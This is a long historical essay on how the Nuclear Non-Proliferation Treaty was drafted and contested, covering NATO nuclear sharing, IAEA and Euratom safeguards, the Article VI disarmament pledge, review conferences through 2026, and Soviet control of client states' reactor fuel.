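Article I of the treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, directly or indirectly "to any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids them from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire such weapons. In Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Both articles apply equally to other nuclear explosive devices.

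| Text | What a nuclear state may not do | A jointly owned NATO fleet | American bombs on allied soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | Put weapons under another state's "national control" | Allowed, with an American veto | Allowed |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Let non-nuclear states take part in ownership, control or use | Banned | Allied role probably banned |
| Final Article I | Transfer weapons or control to "any recipient whatsoever" | Banned if it owns the warheads | Allowed, on the American reading |

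### How American bombs stayed in Europe

The United States interpreted the treaty as banning the transfer of nuclear warheads and bombs, but not of the planes and missiles that carry them. West Germany could therefore own the aircraft and train its pilots to drop American bombs. In peacetime, the bombs at West German air bases remained American property under American guard, so they had not been transferred. Allies could also discuss targets, because this transferred no weapons. American officials held that the treaty would no longer apply if war came and the president released the bombs to West German crews.

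When Rusk sent Article I to Johnson for approval on 15 October 1966, he gave five assurances about it. The article would not change existing arrangements, and it would not affect NATO's planning or its decision to go to war. Washington could assign more submarines to the alliance. Non-nuclear allies could contribute to a joint force, so long as that force did not own the warheads. If European countries ever formed a single federal state, it could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France. Johnson thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that Moscow would accept.

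The point about wartime is the weakest part of this reading. According to the American notes of 24 September, Gromyko and Rusk agreed that the treaty would not govern nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off". The Soviet summary does not mention this agreement. Selezneva points out that pilots who train in peacetime to drop nuclear bombs may also seem to go against the treaty's spirit, even if they are not given the bombs.

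### What Moscow knew

Rusk thought it would be hard to pretend there was a treaty if the two sponsors publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point. American officials therefore wanted the Soviets to stay silent about American interpretations of the treaty. In January 1967 Foster answered twelve questions from West Germany, assuring Bonn that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. He added that the Soviets might not be "enthusiastic about some of our interpretations". Washington reduced the questions to four and cleared the answers with its allies. On 28 April Foster handed them to Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman in Geneva.

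In its answers, the United States said that the treaty did not deal with allied consultation, delivery vehicles or American weapons on allied territory, and that it would cease to be "controlling" once there was a decision to go to war. Selezneva attributes this wartime argument to an American general in 1969, but Moscow had it in writing more than a year before the treaty opened for signature.

The two main accounts differ over the Soviet reply. Alberque reports that Roshchin took the paper without comment and that Soviet speakers in Geneva never disputed it. Selezneva, relying on the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev, writes that Moscow firmly refused to be bound by one-sided interpretations. The Americans replied that Moscow would not be bound and that they alone were responsible for what they told their allies. Both accounts may well be right, since Moscow could have objected privately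 and stayed silent in public. Soviet leaders also told Washington that they would delay ratification until they had heard what the administration said to Congress. American officials put the four answers into the congressional record in July 1968.

Moscow knew how Washington read the treaty when it signed, but there is no evidence that it accepted that reading as correct. Selezneva calls this "an agreement to disagree". Gromyko had warned Rusk against signing a text that both sides knew would lead to contradictory interpretations, but the two governments did roughly that. Since 2014, Russia has accused the United States of violating Article I through NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements.

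Soviet leaders had practical reasons not to press the matter. The Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons on its own allies' territory, and a ban on foreign deployment would have applied to those weapons too. Selezneva writes that Moscow never gave those allies any access to its weapons. That may be too strong, because Pacific Forum (2025) cites Jarosław Pałka's study of the Vistula Programme, a plan to supply nuclear weapons to the Polish army in case of war.

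### Article III and Euratom

The treaty needed a way to verify compliance with Articles I and II. In the autumn of 1965, Soviet officials still argued that each side's intelligence service could do this. By 1967, both powers wanted the IAEA to inspect non-nuclear members. This proposal caused a dispute among America's allies that delayed the treaty for most of a year.

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged to Euratom, a European nuclear community that had its own inspectors. The five non-nuclear members did not want IAEA inspectors to replace Euratom's. They feared that inspectors from communist countries would learn their industrial secrets, and that Euratom would be divided if France kept its bombs and escaped international inspection while its partners accepted it. Moscow objected to relying on Euratom because West Germany's allies would then be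 inspecting West Germany. The Euratom countries resented the deadline in an early American proposal, which gave Euratom three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA, after which the agency's own inspections would apply in any case.

At the end of February 1967, an American *Intelligence Memorandum* (1967) reported that the Geneva committee was filling time with general debate while it waited for the co-chairmen's draft. The Soviet side had first declined to submit an incomplete text, then said it would submit one after consulting its allies. In June Gromyko asked Rusk how soon they could overcome the remaining obstacles, according to the State Department's *Non-Proliferation Treaty; Assurances to Non Nuclear Powers; Latin American Nuclear Free Zone* (1967). On 24 August the two governments presented separate but identical drafts in Geneva, leaving Article III blank.

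The United States and the Soviet Union filled in the missing safeguards article in their joint draft of 18 January 1968. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, but lets it make its agreement with the agency "either individually or together with other States". This wording let Euratom's members negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors, while the IAEA gained the right to verify the results. Moscow could therefore say that the agency had final authority. Working out the details took until 1973, when the IAEA and Euratom signed an agreement.

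The treaty made full-scope safeguards compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. States that refused to join remained subject to the older inspections of particular items, and the nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept inspectors. Johnson tried to reduce this inequality in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA. Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union did not until the 1980s.

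### What other states changed

The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the August 1967 draft, and other governments then spent about nine months trying to improve it. Mexico was among the most successful. At its urging, the two sponsors turned general language about sharing peaceful nuclear technology into a firmer promise in Article IV. They also added Article V, under which non-nuclear members could obtain the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions from nuclear-armed states. Article VII, on the right of regional groups of states to ban nuclear weapons from their territories, supported Mexico's own effort to establish such a ban in Latin America. Under pressure from Mexico, India, Sweden and others, the sponsors added Article VI, a promise to negotiate on disarmament.

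Italy and West Germany disliked the draft's unlimited duration. The sponsors agreed that the treaty would run for twenty-five years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it. Sweden won a provision allowing a review conference every five years. During the General Assembly debate in the spring of 1968, the sponsors made some final changes, including stronger wording on the supply of nuclear equipment and materials.

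The United States and the Soviet Union refused any terms that would have let a non-nuclear member keep a weapons option or tied the treaty to a timetable for limiting their own arsenals. India wanted the right to conduct its own peaceful nuclear explosions. Rusk and the Soviet delegation rejected this because an explosive that could dig a canal could also be used as a weapon. The two governments also rejected proposals to make the treaty conditional on their freezing production of bomb material or ending all nuclear tests.

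Diplomats often call the treaty a "grand bargain", in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civil technology and eventual disarmament. Historians have become more sceptical. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, a review forum (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), discusses articles edited by Roland Popp and Andreas Wenger that question this view. In one of them, Dane Swango argues that Article IV was a small concession for Washington, which went on deciding whom to help according to its broader interests. Popp thinks the treaty made a difference but had only a limited effect at first. The order of the drafting fits Swango's argument, since the two powers settled the weapons articles between themselves before they offered much to anyone else. Still, other governments may have sincerely wanted the later additions, and some might have stayed out without them.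 Gheorghe notes that there is no comparable study of Soviet leaders' views on Article IV.

### The promise of protection in Resolution 255

States that renounced nuclear weapons asked who would defend them against a nuclear attack. In February 1966 Kosygin proposed that nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons against any treaty member that had none on its territory. This promise would have covered Sweden, for example, but not West Germany, where American warheads were stationed. The United States therefore rejected the proposal as another attack on NATO's nuclear arrangements.

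The two powers and Britain settled on a weaker assurance outside the treaty. On 19 June 1968 the Security Council adopted their draft as Resolution 255 by ten votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution recognises that nuclear aggression, or the threat of it, against a non-nuclear state would require the Council and its nuclear-armed permanent members to act immediately. It also welcomes the intention of "certain States" to help any treaty member that became a victim.

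The security assurances added little to existing duties, since the Security Council was already supposed to act against aggression. Any permanent member could veto a response, even to its own attack. The three sponsors also made no promise to refrain from using their nuclear weapons against states that had none. India, which faced a nuclear-armed China, wanted protection that did not depend on joining the treaty. The assurances were most useful to Washington and Moscow as an answer to states that demanded security before signing. They were unlikely to replace an ally for a government that seriously feared attack.

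### The vote, Czechoslovakia and entry into force

The Geneva committee sent the sponsors' revised draft to the General Assembly in March 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union campaigned for it together, and on 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and France, India, Brazil and Argentina were among those that abstained. The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 1 July.

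On the night of 20 August 1968, seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature, Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its government's reforms. Johnson cancelled the announcement of a summit with Kosygin. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in September, but the full Senate adjourned without voting on it. Richard Nixon, then running for president, said he supported the treaty but opposed ratifying it so soon after the invasion.

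The American delay lasted only a few months. President Nixon asked the Senate to proceed in February 1969, and it gave its consent in March by 83 votes to 15. The United States and the Soviet Union completed ratification on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed. The treaty needed ratification by its three sponsors and forty other states, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970.

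The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia was a fairly mild test of the cooperation, because the hard bargaining was over and neither side had to make a new concession. But it gave American opponents of the treaty a good argument for abandoning it, and made West Germans more afraid of Soviet power just as Moscow wanted them to forgo nuclear weapons. Neither Washington nor Moscow used the crisis to reopen the text.

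By the end of 1970, 57 states had joined the treaty (Squassoni, 2021, *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*). France and China, which the treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states, remained outside, as did India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Rusk had told Gromyko in September 1966 that a joint text would not let the two powers force anyone to sign, but would put them in "a much better position to influence" other governments. The states most likely to build a bomb had mostly not signed the text that the two powers now had.

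## The disarmament pledge in Article VI and the fairness of the exemption

Non-nuclear states accepted a ban that exempted five countries. In return they got Article VI, in which all the parties promised to negotiate about disarmament. The promise is one sentence long, and governments have argued over its meaning since they first reviewed the treaty in 1975.

### What the sentence requires

Article VI applies to "each of the Parties to the Treaty", so Mexico has the duty as well as the United States. The parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith", but the text does not require the negotiations to succeed.

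Article VI requires the treaty's parties to negotiate "effective measures" relating to "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date", which in 1968 meant above all the race between Washington and Moscow. The measures must also relate to "nuclear disarmament", for which the article gives no date. The parties must also negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", an old United Nations goal that combined the abolition of nuclear weapons with deep cuts in ordinary armed forces. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) notes that American and Soviet officials both thought such a treaty practically impossible to negotiate. Article VI does not specify any weapons, numbers or penalty for failure.

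### What the non-nuclear states asked for

The joint draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, which states a treaty's aims and creates no duties. Several governments wanted much more. India and Sweden each proposed that states without nuclear weapons give them up as part of a wider agreement, in which the nuclear powers would end all tests, stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, and cut their arsenals. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) calls this a "package deal". Romania asked for a separate article committing the nuclear powers to stop producing nuclear weapons, reduce their stocks and finally destroy them, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a summary of the 1967 debates. Brazil wanted a firm undertaking to stop the arms race.

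America's allies complained too. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told William Foster in May 1967 that the treaty should lead to disarmament, not merely freeze the existing division. Franz Josef Strauss, by then back in the West German cabinet, compared the treaty to the peace terms imposed on Germany at Versailles. Yet both countries were also asking Washington for nuclear protection or a larger say in it, as Harries points out. They probably cared more about their standing than about American disarmament. A State Department planning paper of April 1967 described the general worry as a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

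Mexico looked for a disarmament pledge the sponsors could accept. Its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, told the Geneva committee on 19 September 1967 that demanding specific disarmament measures in the treaty would amount to opposing any treaty. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) records his argument that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude agreements with one another but could certainly promise to try. He called this "an imperfect obligation" because no sanctions would back it, but thought it worth more than a statement of intention.

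His draft was still fairly demanding. It applied only to nuclear-weapon states, which were to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of subjects: a ban on all tests, an end to production, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the removal of nuclear weapons and their means of delivery from national arsenals. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's record of a later meeting, the Canadian delegate, E. L. M. Burns, questioned whether a duty to negotiate was any better than a declared intention.

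The American delegate Adrian Fisher spoke immediately after Castañeda and explained why the United States was about to build a limited defence against missiles. He said this would not speed up the arms race with Moscow. But according to a member of the Mexican delegation, the non-aligned states concluded that the nuclear powers would go on arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

### How the sponsors rewrote the Mexican draft

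Fisher and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, spent October and November 1967 cutting Castañeda's text down to a version both governments could sign. Readers can follow their work almost phrase by phrase in Burr's collection of American records.

Fisher would have preferred to strengthen the preamble rather than add a binding article. His agency feared that such an article would raise the question of verification, on which the two powers had disagreed for years. Roshchin was less worried. "We will be negotiating here for many years," he said, and he saw no harm in recognising that in the treaty.

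The American delegation objected to "all speed" because at a review conference other states might use the phrase to accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their duty. It also opposed any list of measures, since the two sides could not agree on one. Washington would not endorse "nuclear disarmament" except as part of general disarmament, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. A Soviet delegate suggested deleting the word "nuclear".

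The Americans then asked for a reference to verification. The Soviet side refused, arguing that it would make non-nuclear states suspicious when the purpose of the article was "to make points" with them, and that everybody knew Washington would sign nothing it could not verify. The State Department settled for the phrase "effective measures".

Sweden recovered part of what Mexico had lost. Its delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained in February 1968 that the revised duty was considerably weaker than Castañeda's. She asked to add the phrase "at an early date", to put the word "nuclear" before "disarmament", and to mention a complete test ban somewhere in the treaty. The State Department was pleased by her moderation and urged Moscow to agree, mainly to win non-aligned votes. Roshchin accepted the changes on 10 March, and the mention of a test ban went into the preamble.

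The United States and the Soviet Union had less trouble agreeing on a limited disarmament pledge than they had had over West Germany. But the records also show that they took other states' votes seriously enough to revise the text twice after presenting it, strengthening the commitment each time.

### A duty to negotiate or a duty to disarm

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, responded to a General Assembly request for an opinion on whether using or threatening to use nuclear weapons is legal. The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. The court reasoned that Article VI requires states to achieve nuclear disarmament as well as to negotiate for it in good faith. The opinion was not binding.

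*Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ford, 2007) rejects this reading as legally unfounded and useless for judging whether a state is complying. Christopher Ford, then an American official responsible for non-proliferation, argues that the article as written requires only an honest attempt to negotiate, and that it requires this of all states.

The drafting history favours Ford on this point. Castañeda distinguished between promising an agreement and promising to seek one, and chose the second. Myrdal asked for stronger wording, but conceded in the same speech that states could hardly bind themselves in law to reach agreements. The court's reading gives the non-nuclear states a binding commitment to reach agreement, which their own negotiators had said they could not get.

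Even the narrower duty is demanding, because a government that refuses to talk, or talks while determined never to agree, is not negotiating in good faith. In practice, though, negotiation also requires a willing partner. The United States can say that it offered talks and China declined, while China can say that the offer was an attempt to shift responsibility from the countries with the largest arsenals. Each may then claim to be complying while no negotiation takes place.

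No court has settled whether the nuclear powers have kept the disarmament pledge in Article VI. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, brought cases against nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed them because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

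### The record in warheads

The table gives rounded totals of the warheads in each country's military stockpile, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The American figures up to 1995 come from numbers the US government has declassified. The others are estimates by outside researchers, mainly at the Federation of American Scientists. Older estimates of the Soviet arsenal are higher, reaching about 45,000 in 1986.

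| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 39,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | 63,000 |
| 1995 | 11,000 | 18,000 | 29,000 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 | 8,000 |

In the eighteen years after the two powers promised to end the arms race "at an early date", their combined stockpile grew by more than half. The Soviet arsenal more than quadrupled. The American arsenal shrank in number because Washington retired many battlefield and air-defence weapons, but Washington also put far more warheads on long-range missiles.

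The two governments did negotiate during these years. On the day the treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that they would soon discuss limits on long-range nuclear weapons and on defences against them. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, until November 1969. In May 1972 the talks produced a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze did not limit warheads, and both sides went on fitting several to one missile. A second agreement, signed in 1979, set broader limits, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan followed and the Senate never approved it.

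On Ford's reading, Article VI calls for negotiation, so SALT was fairly good evidence that the two powers were complying. It was much weaker evidence that they were bringing the arms race to an early end. A non-nuclear state looking at the numbers in 1980 had reason to think the agreements managed the competition without reducing it.

Large cuts came with the end of the Cold War. A 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and a 1991 treaty reduced long-range forces. In 1991 and 1992 the presidents in Washington and Moscow also withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons without a treaty, by each announcing matching steps. *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021) includes these announcements among its cases of cooperation, and the announcements are a good example of parallel restraint. By 2018, Burr writes, the two arsenals were 85 percent below their Cold War levels. The timing suggests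 that the collapse of the rivalry, and later of the Soviet Union itself, contributed far more to these cuts than Article VI did.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. This slightly overstates how continuous the limits were, since President Ronald Reagan stopped observing the unratified SALT limits in 1986 and the next treaty on long-range weapons took effect only in 1994. The two governments were negotiating at that time, though, whereas Kimball reports that no nuclear-armed states are now negotiating limits or reductions.

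### The review conferences from 1975 to 1995

The sponsors had offered other governments regular reviews partly as compensation for the vague wording of Article VI. According to British notes for a meeting with West German officials, quoted by Harries, reviews would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found the results unsatisfactory. Sweden proposed making lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the sponsors refused. A dissatisfied majority could therefore do little except complain or refuse to agree to a final document.

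At the first conference, in Geneva in 1975, a group of developing countries proposed that the nuclear powers suspend tests and cut their missile forces in stages as more states joined the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union refused. Inga Thorsson, the Swedish president of the conference, wrote a compromise declaration herself and persuaded the delegates to accept it. The 1980 conference ended without a declaration, largely because of disputes over the arms race and the lack of a test ban.

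The 1985 conference succeeded in worse conditions. Arsenals were near their peak, and in 1981 Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under safeguards. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their disputes and worked for agreement. The Soviet Union had just suspended its own nuclear tests and could easily have made the American refusal to do the same the central issue, but it seems to have held back. The final declaration recorded that the parties disagreed about the urgency of a test ban. In 1990, when relations between the superpowers were far better, the conference failed because Mexico and others would not accept a document without a firmer commitment on testing. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* lists final declarations for 1975 and 1985 but none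 for 1980 or 1990.

These results depended less on the state of the arms race than on how hard the non-nuclear states pressed and whether the two powers wanted a document badly enough to help draft one.

When the treaty's twenty-five-year term ran out in the spring of 1995, its members met in New York to decide how long to extend it. Harries describes the fixed term as a pressure valve, because it let non-nuclear states treat their sacrifice as partly conditional. On 11 May the members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. Renewing it for another fixed period would have preserved the non-nuclear states' leverage.

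In exchange for the treaty's extension in 1995, the nuclear-weapon states accepted a programme that included a complete test ban by 1996, talks on ending the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the American Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has not entered into force. The talks on bomb material have not begun. The extension gave non-nuclear states lasting assurance about their neighbours, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

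### The ban treaty

At the 2000 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The 2010 conference also reached agreement, but the 2005 and 2015 conferences did not, although the dispute that ended the 2015 meeting was about a proposed conference on the Middle East.

By then many governments had stopped expecting the reviews to produce disarmament. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess nuclear weapons, use them or threaten to use them. Burr traces growing support for the treaty partly to disappointment over Article VI. The treaty binds only its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons disreputable, as earlier treaties did with landmines.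 The nuclear-weapon states say it distracts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Harries warned in 2015 that similar complaints about conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons only helped those who claimed the five states were not serious about disarmament.

### The failed conference of 2026

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft and four revisions. He never asked the delegates to adopt the last revision because he had concluded there was no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) quotes him as saying that no single state had therefore blocked it.

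The immediate quarrel was over paragraph 15, which included the statement that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks.

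Accounts differ on how much this paragraph contributed to the conference's failure. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that divisions over Iran defeated the last efforts to reach agreement. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the conference hostage. Viet called paragraph 15 "a very important reason" but said there were difficulties in more than one section. Chatham House considers Iran the primary cause but says something else might have broken the talks if Iran had not. Kimball considers American insistence on the paragraph a key reason for the failure, but thinks the weakness of the disarmament section was the worse failing.

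That section had shrunk considerably. According to the United Nations account, the final draft dropped the first draft's references to the urgency of disarmament, no first use of nuclear weapons and a successor to New START. It also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not allow five states to keep their weapons indefinitely. Instead of negotiations, it called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future talks. The majority kept a passage supporting the test ban despite American opposition.

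Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together at a conference to remove specific commitments. The five cooperated to protect the exemption even though, at the same conference, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, China rejected a US proposal for talks, and Western governments condemned Russia's war in Ukraine.

The evidence points to Iran as the immediate cause of the failure. The five nuclear-weapon states had already weakened the disarmament text until they could accept it, and no account names a non-nuclear state that was ready to reject the document for that reason. But since Viet never put the draft to the conference, nobody knows whether any would have done so. A group including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and Mexico said afterwards that it had expected more flexibility from the five.

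On the last day, the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China objected, and Viet found no consensus for it either.

### Is the exemption fair?

In the 1960s, India complained that the treaty restricted countries without nuclear weapons and left alone those that had them. It argued that a state building its thousandth bomb added to the danger as surely as one building its first, so a fair treaty would stop both. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, its leaders spoke of "nuclear apartheid". The exemption is also oddly drawn, because it rewards states for having exploded a nuclear device early, before 1 January 1967, regardless of what they had done with their weapons or might do later.

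India had other reasons to stay out. Harries writes that it was already moving towards a weapon by the mid-1960s, and *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, argues from archival documents that idealistic language served to hide the pursuit of national interests. This is good evidence about why India refused to sign, but it does not make the charge of inequality false, since Sweden and Mexico made the same objection and signed anyway.

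Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation under President Jimmy Carter, defended the inequality in the 1980s. He argued that an unequal arrangement can be just if it leaves everyone safer than the available equal ones would. No government knew how to abolish nuclear weapons for all states quickly, or how to verify that they were gone. Allowing any state to have them would bring more weapons into more disputes, and the neighbours of a new nuclear state would suffer first. Non-nuclear states therefore had reason to accept the exemption for their own sake, provided that it was temporary and that the exempt states worked to reduce the danger.

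Much of this seems right, and most governments behaved as if they believed it. However, the argument depends on how long the exemption lasts. If large arsenals carry some small chance of nuclear war each year, an arrangement that is safer than the alternatives for twenty years, while the parties negotiate, may not be safer over a century if nothing changes. The argument also relies on the nuclear-weapon states behaving responsibly, and the non-nuclear states have almost no means to enforce this. *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, describes the critics' view that the exempt states escape scrutiny, reinterpret their duties and make exceptions for their friends, then ask others to accept stricter controls. One of the volume's authors, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, presided over the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, and he too calls the unequal obligations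 a legitimate grievance.

Critics reply to Nye that if the exemption was conditional, it lapses when the condition is not met. This could mean that the five nuclear-weapon states have lost their claim to keep their weapons, or that all other states are now free to build them.

The first of these arguments is better. If the promise to work towards disarmament was part of what justified the exemption, a state that stops working towards it can no longer use that promise as a justification. At most it can say that its weapons still keep others safer, and it would have to show this for its own arsenal.

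It is much harder to argue that the non-nuclear states are released from their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They signed knowing that the sponsors had refused to make the treaty conditional on particular disarmament measures. More importantly, each state made its promise to its neighbours as well as to the nuclear powers. If Brazil built a bomb because Washington and Moscow had not disarmed, Argentina, which has broken no promise, would bear much of the risk. The unfairness therefore gives non-nuclear states a strong claim against the five nuclear powers but little justification for building nuclear weapons.

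### Defections or resentment

Izumi Nakamitsu, the senior United Nations official for disarmament, said after the 2026 conference that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the treaty even if the pledge to disarm went unmet. But so far there is little sign that the broken pledge has caused any country to leave the treaty or cheat.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, in 1993 and again in 2003, and it cited American threats and the conduct of the IAEA. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, but regional ambitions and fears explain those programmes better than Article VI does. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Membership more than tripled after 1970, to 191 states. Many joined while the superpowers' arsenals were still growing, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted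 disarmament. France, China and South Africa joined in the early 1990s, as the arsenals shrank, but each had its own reasons, and South Africa had already given up its bombs.

There is better evidence that resentment has made the treaty harder to strengthen. In the 1990s the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Miller and colleagues describe strong resistance to such reforms among non-aligned states, which see them as adding duties for themselves but not for the five nuclear-weapon states. Brazil made the link explicit in its 2008 national defence strategy, which ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. But resentment may not be Brazil's only reason, because it also has an enrichment plant and a naval reactor programme that it does not want inspectors to see too closely.

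Harries suggested in 2015 that if the bargain were failing, members might stop attending the reviews, or the treaty's traditional supporters might stop defending it. Neither had happened by 2026, when diplomats from 130 states came to New York and generally reaffirmed their support. Refusing stricter inspection is an easier way to protest than leaving, and a state can do it without wanting a bomb. But refusal leaves inspectors with less access in any state that does want one.

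## Soviet control of client states through reactor fuel

The Soviet Union designed its reactor exports to avoid leaving plutonium behind in client states, because inspectors can only report that plutonium is missing. It supplied the reactor, manufactured the fuel, and took the used fuel back after some years of cooling. It did not sell plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The United States had no part in these contracts, so they were a case of parallel restraint. The controls worked well where a client state had no other source of fuel, but Romania and North Korea escaped most of them by turning to reactors that run on natural uranium.

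### From the fuel factory to the Urals

William Potter's *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* (1985) dates the strict Soviet export policy to 1958, when Moscow was growing uneasy about its help to China. By 1960 Soviet engineers had begun building power reactors in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, a comparison of American and Russian nuclear exports. The main export, which came in the 1970s, was the VVER-440, a water-cooled reactor with an electrical output of about 440 megawatts. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Finland ran it, and Poland started building four but never finished them.

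*Nuclear Power in the Soviet Bloc* (Davey 1982), a study for the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, reports that several allies had uranium, but that Soviet companies, or joint companies the Soviets dominated, controlled the mines. Only the Soviet Union could enrich the uranium, and Davey found no evidence that any ally made fuel elements. *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, a history of the Soviet nuclear industry, describes how trains carried the finished fuel from a factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow, to the power stations. Used fuel stayed in pools of water beside the reactor until its heat and radioactivity had fallen. Soviet trains were then supposed to carry it to Mayak, in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had made the plutonium for its first bomb. A new civil reprocessing plant there, RT-1, would separate the plutonium and the leftover uranium.

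The Soviet Union made it harder for client states to build a bomb by supplying their reactor fuel, barring them from enrichment and reprocessing, and taking back used fuel. A VVER-440 replaces about a third of its fuel at each reload, so a government that broke its promises risked losing electricity fairly soon. Without an enrichment or reprocessing plant, a client could not get bomb material from either fresh or used fuel. Fuel take-back protected Moscow if a new government took power or the existing one changed its mind. If a client later built a secret reprocessing plant, it would have only the last few years' fuel to reprocess, instead of everything the reactor had ever discharged.

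The type of reactor supplied to client states, the VVER, also made the fuel easier to control. Operators have to shut down a VVER and open it to change the fuel, which is hard to hide from inspectors. The other main Soviet design, the RBMK, grew out of military plutonium reactors, and operators can change its fuel while it runs. This makes it easier to remove fuel early, when its plutonium is best suited to bombs. The Soviet Union built RBMKs only on its own territory. Fear of proliferation is a likely reason, but secrecy about a design with military origins could also explain it.

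### The plutonium in one reactor's used fuel

According to *Difficult Legacy*, a 1996 report by Cochran, Bowling and Powers for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, a VVER-440 running at 70 percent of its capacity discharges about 12.3 tonnes of used fuel a year, and each tonne contains about 9 kilograms of plutonium. That is about 111 kilograms of plutonium a year, almost 14 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

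The cooling period multiplies this figure, because the client holds several years' fuel at once.

| Used fuel held at one VVER-440 | Fuel | Plutonium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's discharge | 12.3 tonnes | 111 kg | 14 |
| Two years' | 24.6 tonnes | 221 kg | 28 |
| Five years' | 61.5 tonnes | 554 kg | 69 |
| Ten years' | 123 tonnes | 1,107 kg | 138 |

A client could not have turned all of this plutonium into weapons. Some is always lost in separation, and plutonium from a power reactor is harder to build a bomb with than plutonium made for weapons, although the IAEA counts them alike. The client would also have needed a hidden reprocessing plant. But if it had one ready, it could have turned used fuel into finished bomb parts in one to three months, by the IAEA's estimate, and a promise to return the fuel later would not have prevented this.

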